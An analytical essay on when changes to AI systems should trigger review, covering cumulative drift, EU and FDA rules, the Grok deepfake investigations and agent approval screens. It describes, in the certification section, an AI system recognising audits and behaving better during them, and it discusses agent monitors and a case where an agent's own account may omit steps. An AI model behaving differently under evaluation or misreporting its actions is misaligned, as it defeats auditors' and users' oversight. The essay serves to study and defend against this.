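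The agent could ask a better question, such as whether to delete the branches from the shared server or only from the developer's computer, instead of showing a deletion command with buttons to approve or refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. Yan proposes that users get a short countdown to cancel reversible actions instead of approving each one. The countdown would suit the experienced Claude Code users described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), who turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

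A countdown does not protect against an action that finishes in a second and cannot be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on. Suppose such a change would cost 1,000,000 if it went wrong, and a careful engineer can review it for 100 and catch 90% of errors. If the classifier has already stopped 89% of the harmful changes, and the engineer is equally good at spotting the rest, the extra review is worthwhile when at least about one in a thousand proposed changes would be harmful. A company might make only a few such changes a week, so the engineer could read each one properly.

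## Small changes that add up

Saving careful review for the few largest changes works well when a single large change causes the harm. But a system can also change substantially through many small updates, none of which is large enough to trigger a review.

Suppose a review starts when a change exceeds 1.0 on some scale, and five updates each move a system 0.4 in the same direction.

| Update | Distance from the previous version | Distance from the last reviewed version |
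|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 (review) |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the baseline is the previous version, no update starts a review, and the system ends up 2.0 away from the last reviewed version. If the baseline is the last reviewed version, the third update starts a review. Once the reviewer approves version 3, it becomes the new baseline, and updates 4 and 5 go ahead without another review.

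A baseline that moves with every release therefore puts no limit on the total change. Fifty such updates would move the system a distance of 20 from the reviewed version. A baseline that stays fixed between reviews keeps the system within 1.0 of the reviewed version, as long as the company measures each new version before releasing it.

The change plan for Fibresolve, the lung-disease program, allowed version 2's sensitivity to be up to ten percentage points lower than version 1's. If each later version only had to come within ten points of its predecessor, sensitivity could fall from 41% to about 31% and then to about 21%. The plan's fixed minimum of 30% would prevent the second drop.

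Even a fixed baseline moves at each review. After ten reviews like the one in the table, the system would be 12 away from the first version. Reviewers would have approved every stage, perhaps without ever comparing the latest version with the first.

### How the law treats a series of changes

American medical-device regulation measures software changes against a fixed baseline. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a manufacturer should compare each changed device with the version in its most recent clearance, however many small changes it has made since. Once the accumulated changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k). It should assess simultaneous changes both separately and together.

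The new submission should also describe some of the changes that did not trigger it. For example, the manufacturer should mention a reworded warning, because the original submission would have listed the device's warnings, but can leave out a new printer driver. FDA staff can then judge the accumulated differences instead of only the latest one. This requires the manufacturer to keep a record of every change and be able to compare the current device with an old one.

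The EU's one-third compute rule is less clear about successive changes. The European Commission (2025) refers to the compute used in "the modification", in the singular. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not specify whether one company's modifications add up over time. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the threshold was 5 trillion tokens. A company that modifies this model three times, training it on 2 trillion new tokens each time, uses 6 trillion in total, but no single modification passes the threshold.

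There are good reasons to add small changes together. Training on the same 6 trillion tokens would probably change the model about as much in three stages as in one. The Commission already uses a running total for the separate threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A provider whose estimate is below that threshold should keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, in case later training brings the total above it. Orrick cites this emphasis on cumulative compute when it advises companies to track their modifications.

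Adding modifications together would bring few extra companies over the threshold. A company that fine-tunes the example model on a billion tokens at a time would need about 5,000 rounds to reach it.

Even with this reading, the rule would miss changes that several companies make in turn. If three companies each trained the model on 2 trillion tokens and passed it on, none of them would reach 5 trillion. Perhaps nobody would have the figures to calculate the total, because Orrick notes that the AI Act does not require modifiers to report their changes to the original provider. It suggests that providers require such reports by contract.

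The Act's definition of substantial modification for high-risk systems also refers to "a change" in the singular. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the definition, so that providers do not avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. But Schnurr also suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification. Everyday development could continue between reassessments. Schnurr acknowledges that the reassessments would add to the compliance burden and does not propose an interval for them.

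The interval between reassessments would matter a great deal. Suppose retraining the recruiting tool every three months lowers the share of women on the shortlist by one percentage point each time, from 48% to 44% over a year. The provider might reasonably consider each fall too small to affect compliance. At an annual reassessment it would have to justify the full four-point fall, but by then the tool would have ranked a year's applicants.

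### A change that reaches other systems

Small changes can also combine across systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, a planned update to the program that estimates surgical risk (System A) could worsen the warnings that another program (System C) gives nurses. System C sets tight alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to spare nurses unnecessary alarms. The example also includes System B, which uses A's estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic, and System D, which helps to allocate beds and plan discharges based partly on C's estimates of who will deteriorate.

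Suppose that, after the update, A correctly moves many elderly patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. C will then apply its looser alarm limits to them. But C's vendor may have tested those limits mainly on younger patients, because few elderly patients were in the low-risk group before the update. Nurses might therefore get a warning too late, and D might recommend moving a patient out of intensive care too soon.

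A useful trigger would have to measure C's inputs, because C's software has not changed and a fixed baseline for it would not help. If 10% of the low-risk patients in C's validation data were over 75, for instance, and the figure on the ward rose to 30%, the hospital would have a reason to test C again. The hospital would need to know the first figure, which it would probably have to get from C's vendor. Schnurr also finds it unclear which system counts as modified in such a case, and whether the vendors or the hospital should be responsible.

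### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can break a user's instruction through a series of steps the user has permitted. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. The paper's main example involves an attacker, but the same failure could happen by accident.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". To check its sums, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and adds the totals at the bottom. Later it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to read invoices, write files and email the auditor, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

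Adding up a risk score for each step would not catch this, because reading the invoices, copying rows into a working file and emailing the auditor might each score zero. To see the problem, somebody has to trace the file back to the invoices and compare it with the original instruction.

The reviewer therefore needs the user's restriction in its exact words, the exact file and recipient, and the file's history. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records these from what the agent actually does, since the agent's own account might leave out the copying. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor applies a cautious rule:

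ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ … ∪ ancestry of input k

The new file's history includes the history of everything that went into it. In the invoice case, the monitor must also record whether the agent summed the raw rows or copied them, because a proper file of totals and a copy both come from those rows. If part of the history is missing, the monitor reports the result as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

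The approval screen then combines these facts into a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer decides whether that breaks the instruction. Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others in a study of 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person decided on six unsafe and six harmless requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
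|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed for such cases and suggest showing the derivation step by step.

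The study also provides little evidence about fatigue, which seemed to affect Anthropic's testers after dozens of prompts. The study's volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe, a much higher share than a reviewer would normally see. Reading the new screen also took about twice as long as reading a short description.

The monitor did better without a reviewer. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 unsafe actions (89.2%) and wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless ones. It caught 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20.0% when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. The researchers also had it block every action it flagged or could not judge. Across 240 runs with two small language models, the number of runs with unsafe effects fell from 110 to 13. In another 240 runs on harmless tasks, the number of tasks completed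 fell from 214 to 206.

These results depend on a complete record. When parts of it were missing, the monitor caught only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%. An ordinary office's records may have such gaps, because not every program logs what an agent copies. The test cases were also repeated variants of 24 scripted situations, so the catch rate in real work could be quite different.

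### Four remedies and their costs

For updates to a system, the main alternatives to judging each change alone are a fixed baseline, a running total, a calendar review and a change budget. Let x₀ be the system's score at its last review and xₙ its score after n updates. Then

distance from the fixed baseline = |xₙ − x₀|

running total = |x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|

The distance and the running total are equal if every update moves the score in the same direction. If one update adds 0.6 and the next subtracts 0.6, the distance is 0 but the running total is 1.2.

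A change budget sets in advance how much total change a company may make before the next review. Each update uses up part of the budget, and the company has to seek a review before releasing an update that would exceed it. The table applies each remedy with a limit of 1.0 and assumes all the updates happen within a year.

| Remedy | Five updates of +0.4 | +0.6, then −0.6 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
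| Fixed baseline | Review at the third | No review | Keeping the reviewed version available for comparison |
| Running total | Review at the third | Review at the second | Measuring every update, with more false alarms |
| Annual review | Review after the fifth | Review at the end of the year | A review even if nothing has changed |
| Change budget | Review before the third | Review before the second | Estimating each change in advance and rationing updates |

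A fixed baseline misses changes that cancel out. Often this is harmless, because the system is back where it started. But if one update made the recruiting tool worse for older applicants and the next repaired it, the people it rejected in between would still have lost their interviews. Changes can also cancel out within an averaged score. The L1 distance avoids this problem for the groups or abilities that the tester measures separately.

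A running total has the same weakness if a company adds gains and losses with their signs, since +0.6 and −0.6 sum to zero. Adding their sizes instead solves that problem but makes the total sensitive to noise. If measurement error makes every update seem to move the system by 0.05, the total passes 1.0 at the twenty-first update even if the system hasn't changed. A running total of compute can also overstate change, because training that reverses an earlier modification still adds to the total.

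Calendar reviews can miss a lot of change between dates. A system that moves 0.4 a month would be 4.8 from its baseline by an annual review. However, a calendar review happens whether or not anyone notices or measures an update, so it could catch the problem with the hospital's alarms if the reviewer tested the linked systems together. The review needs its own fixed baseline, because a reviewer who compares the system only with last month's version will find little change.

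A change budget gives a company a reason to combine or drop unnecessary updates, but the company might also postpone a useful repair to save room for a new feature. Exempting urgent repairs would help, although the exempt changes could also add up. Budgets work better for agents when the harm is easy to count. An agent allowed to spend up to €50 per purchase could spend €500 in ten purchases, but a daily budget of €100 would stop it after two €50 purchases. That budget would not stop an agent from sending the invoice file, because sending it costs nothing.

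For the recruiting tool, a fixed baseline with an annual review probably gives the most benefit for the effort. The retailer can easily rerun the same thousand old applications after every retraining and compare the results with those of the assessed version. The annual review can then use recent applications, because tests on the old ones would miss changes in who is applying.

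## Who sets the threshold and who checks it

Comparing the recruiting tool with its assessed version each year protects applicants only if whoever makes the comparison reports a bad result. Under most of the schemes described so far, the company that makes the comparison would also have to pay for the review.

Every change trigger involves the powers to choose the measure, set the cut-off, judge whether a particular change crosses it, and check that judgement. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the cut-off as a policy choice, which is a reason to have someone who answers to the public set it. But a well-chosen cut-off achieves little if the company alone decides which changes cross it.

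| Trigger | Chooses the measure | Sets the cut-off | Judges each change | Checks the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, EU AI Act | EU legislature | EU legislature, in words, with Commission guidelines to follow | The provider or the company making the change | National authorities |
| General-purpose models, EU AI Act | Commission | Commission | The company modifying the model | The AI Office |
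| Online services, UK | Parliament | Parliament, in words | The service's provider | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer | The developer | The developer | Evaluators the developer admits |
| Agent products | The vendor | The vendor, with some settings left to users and administrators | A program or the user | Mostly the vendor |

The developer keeps the first three powers even where a law covers safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 does. Vendors of agent products often share the power to set the cut-off. Anthropic, for example, lets users and employers write rules for Claude Code but keeps some limits of its own.

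### The Grok image case

The AI company xAI built Grok as a general chatbot, and the social network X then embedded a version of it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* points out that this gave Grok, and its ability to make deepfakes, a much wider audience. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short prompt, and it would generate an image of that person undressed. Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

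UK and EU law already required a risk assessment before a change of this kind if the change was large enough. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a provider to make a further assessment before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". Section 9(4) applies this duty to illegal content and section 11(4) to content that harms children. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year, and also before they deploy features likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

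The UK duty depends on how much the service changes, while the EU duty depends on how much the risk changes. An engineer can tell that adding an image editor alters a service's design without having to estimate any harm. But to know whether the EU duty applies, a company needs a rough idea of the risk, which the assessment is meant to provide. A company that wrongly expects little harm may therefore skip the assessment that would have corrected its mistake.

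Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it had complied with its duties. X answered in time, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into several possible failures by X, including not updating its risk assessment before making significant changes.

The Commission opened its own case on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The provisions at issue are Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2), according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks child safety fears trigger DSA probe*. Opening the case did not amount to a finding that X broke the law.

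Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X responded by referring the BBC to an earlier post by its Safety account, which warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The warning may deter some users, but it does not show whether X assessed the feature before launching it.

### Where the two cases stand

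Ofcom's case is still open but has narrowed. In February, Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act limits its power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). The investigation therefore covers the spread of sexual deepfakes on X, but does not cover xAI. The same month, Ofcom confirmed in *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026) that it had issued no contravention notice to either company.

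Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, describes a further narrowing of the investigation. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age gates, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem at once. Ofcom then set aside the duties that protect children from harmful content, including section 11(4), without making a finding on them. It is still examining X's duties on illegal content, including section 9(4). If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke them, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

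The Commission had not decided its case either when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. By then X had produced three annual risk reports under the DSA, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned or assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

The omission may come down to what X counted as its service. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, so X's reports should have covered it. If X took the opposite view, it would not have asked whether the change was "critical". A platform that chooses the measure can therefore also choose which system to measure, and Vergnolle wants the Commission to stop platforms from leaving out integrated services as they please. X may still have assessed Grok in a document that is not public, since such an assessment can appear outside the annual report.

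The meaning of "significant" may matter less here than for the recruiting tool. Ofcom's *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* tells services that host images to consider how people might post edited ones, including images edited with the service's own tools, and gives deepfakes as an example. It would be hard to argue that a tool for editing photographs of real people, offered to everyone on a large social network, fell below the threshold.

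### The case for each decider

The main argument for letting developers judge their own changes is that they know what a system can do, and when it will launch, before any regulator does, as X did with Grok. There may be no practical alternative for checks that have to happen before launch. The objection is that the developer bears the burden of the review and the delay, while other people suffer most of the harm. A developer may also know less about its own system than outsiders assume if it employs few people to look for problems. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, though the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter.

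A regulator gains nothing from launching a feature, and Ofcom can compel a company to hand over information. Regulators can also reject a company's own assessment. On 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the European Commission's provisional view that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission had opened the case in April 2024, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports. A regulator that takes more than two and a half years to reach a provisional view can punish a bad judgement, but it cannot stop the change from going ahead.

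UK enforcement also relies on companies' own assessments. The law firm Wiggin reports that Ofcom has reminded platforms to review their assessments at least once a year and to update them before any significant change. In October 2026, Ofcom opened a case on whether Meta had met these duties (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). Figueiredo and Hersey (2026), in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace*, criticise the lack of transparency about what happens to the assessments. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether the regulator accepted a company's judgement or never looked at it. Regulators are also not fully independent. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on the EU to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

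Standards bodies could make every company run the same test, so that a two-point shift in one recruiting tool meant the same as a two-point shift in another. The usual worry is that many of the experts who have the time and knowledge to write a standard work for companies, and will prefer limits their employers already meet. The process can also be slow, as the AI Act's late standards show. *Update Opacity* adds a reason for caution about common limits, because the right measures and thresholds depend on what a system is for and where people use it. Standards bodies are therefore probably better suited to deciding how to test a change than how much change is acceptable.

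Users often know best how much an error would harm them, but Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants approved many actions they should have refused. An administrator can set a rule once instead of reading hundreds of prompts, but the administrator works for the retailer, not its applicants.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would divide the judgement between the original developer and the company that modifies the model. Their test for a substantial modification combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a search for risks that the change has introduced or made worse. The developer would test the base model under general conditions, and the modifying company would test the new version in the setting where it will be used. Both could then try to reproduce a harmful answer on a preserved copy of the base model. If the base model does not produce the harm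 under standard tests, the modification or its setting is the more likely cause.

This gives each company a reason to examine the other's work, because neither wants the blame. Hacker and Holweg would strengthen that incentive by treating a company that substantially modifies a model as its manufacturer under EU product liability law, so that injured people could sue it. The arrangement is weaker when both companies would prefer to find no important change. It would also require the original developer to keep old versions, which a hosted service may stop offering.

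### Updates that users cannot see

Users can contest a change only if they know about it. *Update Opacity*, an analysis from June 2026 by the philosophers Andrea Ferrario and Joshua Hatherley, concerns users who can't tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant information. In other cases it is in technical documents that the user has no time to open or cannot understand.

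The paper's main example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months of use, a firmware upgrade changes the hospital's CT scans, and the provider retrains the model on newer cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, and the update stays within the limits of the original assessment, so it is not a substantial modification. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and it switches between treatment and transfer more often in borderline cases. Experienced staff notice the difference almost at once but don't know its cause.

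Suppose that four days later a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient who needed a transfer, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but nobody can show that the doctor knew how the system had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a second, lower threshold that triggers disclosure instead of a new assessment. The provider keeps a list of measurements of how well the system works, m, and compares the list after each update with the list from when the system first went into use:

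disclose the update if Δ(m at first use, m now) > ε

Here Δ can be the L1 distance, and ε must be small enough that disclosure happens before the system leaves its assessed range. Because the baseline stays fixed, small updates add up. Doctors would see a one-line notice in the program they already use, with a short comparison one click away, and auditors would get the full record. If the provider decides that an update falls below the threshold, it is responsible for that decision and must document it so that somebody can review it later.

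The choice of measurements matters at least as much as ε. In an invented version of the stroke case, ε is 0.10.

| Measurement | At first use | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Share of over-75s recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The distance is 0.13, so the doctors get a notice. If the provider had never measured the over-75s separately, the distance would be 0.02 and the doctors would not get one. The provider chooses what to measure, how to calculate the distance and the value of ε, and then applies the rule to its own update. An auditor could question the result afterwards, but only from a record of what the provider chose to measure. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the scheme, and they leave it to future work to find out which notices help people use a changed system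 well.

### A certificate with a failure rate and an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, published in October, would replace the question of whether a change was important with a claim that lapses by itself. The company using a system would certify that it fails less often than a stated rate, on a stated mix of tasks and at a stated level of confidence. The certificate covers one exact configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools and memory, and expires after a set number of tasks.

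For example, the limit might be a 5% failure rate, with at most a 2.5% chance of certifying a system that reaches or exceeds it. An auditor who tests 400 tasks can accept up to 11 failures, or 2.75%. The observed rate has to be well below 5% because a system that normally fails 5% of the time could, by luck, fail less often on those 400 tasks.

Any change to the configuration voids the certificate, so nobody has to judge whether the change was significant. This rule would have caught the single instruction that made Claude Code worse, but it would also catch every harmless edit. Each repeated audit also gives a bad version another chance to pass. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification with three rules for how much risk of error to allow in each audit. The unacceptable versions failed exactly 5% of the time.

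| Permitted risk of error | Acceptable versions certified | Simulations in which an unacceptable version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Halved at each audit | 21% | 1% |
| The same at each audit | 94% | 23% |
| Partly restored after each pass | 92% | 34% |

The first rule is safe but would soon stop a company from updating anything. The third has a mathematical limit on the share of certificates that go to unacceptable versions, which deVadoss thinks is arguably what a regulator cares about. But in this simulation it did slightly worse than the second rule on both counts.

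The proposal is most useful for how it handles cheating. A company can describe its workload as easier than it is. In simulated cases where the true failure rate was above the limit, this raised the chance of certification from 0.2% to 46%. A large enough penalty, based on the gap between the company's description and its real traffic, brought the chance back to 0.2%. An AI system might also recognise an audit and behave better during it. A system with a true failure rate of 6% that recognised every test and cut its failures by 60% would pass 74% of the time. deVadoss proposes that the auditor choose some of the system's real tasks at random, commit to that choice in secret beforehand, and grade them afterwards. The system then can't tell which tasks will be graded, and its chance of passing falls to 0.2%.

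A low average failure rate can hide harm to a small group. If a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% of the time for everyone else, an audit of 400 tasks would certify the system 85% of the time. Certifying it separately for that group would take about 31,200 tasks.

deVadoss divides the powers more explicitly than most existing rules do. The company declares its configuration and workload, an independent party draws the audit sample, and the regulator sets the overall risk of error and decides which groups need their own guarantee. Cloud platforms, app stores, payment companies or insurers could demand a valid certificate before doing business. However, this list of roles does not include who chooses the 5%, which is the most contestable number of all. deVadoss also leaves open who would oversee the platforms. The results come from simulations alone,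 and the sealed audit needs somebody independent to grade real tasks, which would be much easier for a misdirected email than for a wrongful rejection.

### Whether outside evaluators can contest a judgement

The most direct check on a developer is an outsider who can see the same evidence and disagree in public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information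 and ask for delays.

METR has used its access to dispute a developer's account of how much had changed. In November 2026, it criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this conclusion on its own forecast.

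An evaluator with good access can contest, within months instead of years, a developer's finding that nothing important changed. The evaluator cannot overturn that finding, because the developer still decides whether its own threshold has been met. Readers may also struggle to judge who is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. At OpenAI, an assessor might be unable to examine a disputed update that fell outside the agreed scope.

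These arrangements also depend on the developer's consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier developers and let the government block risky training. An evaluator who disagreed with a developer could then take the evidence to someone with the power to act on it.
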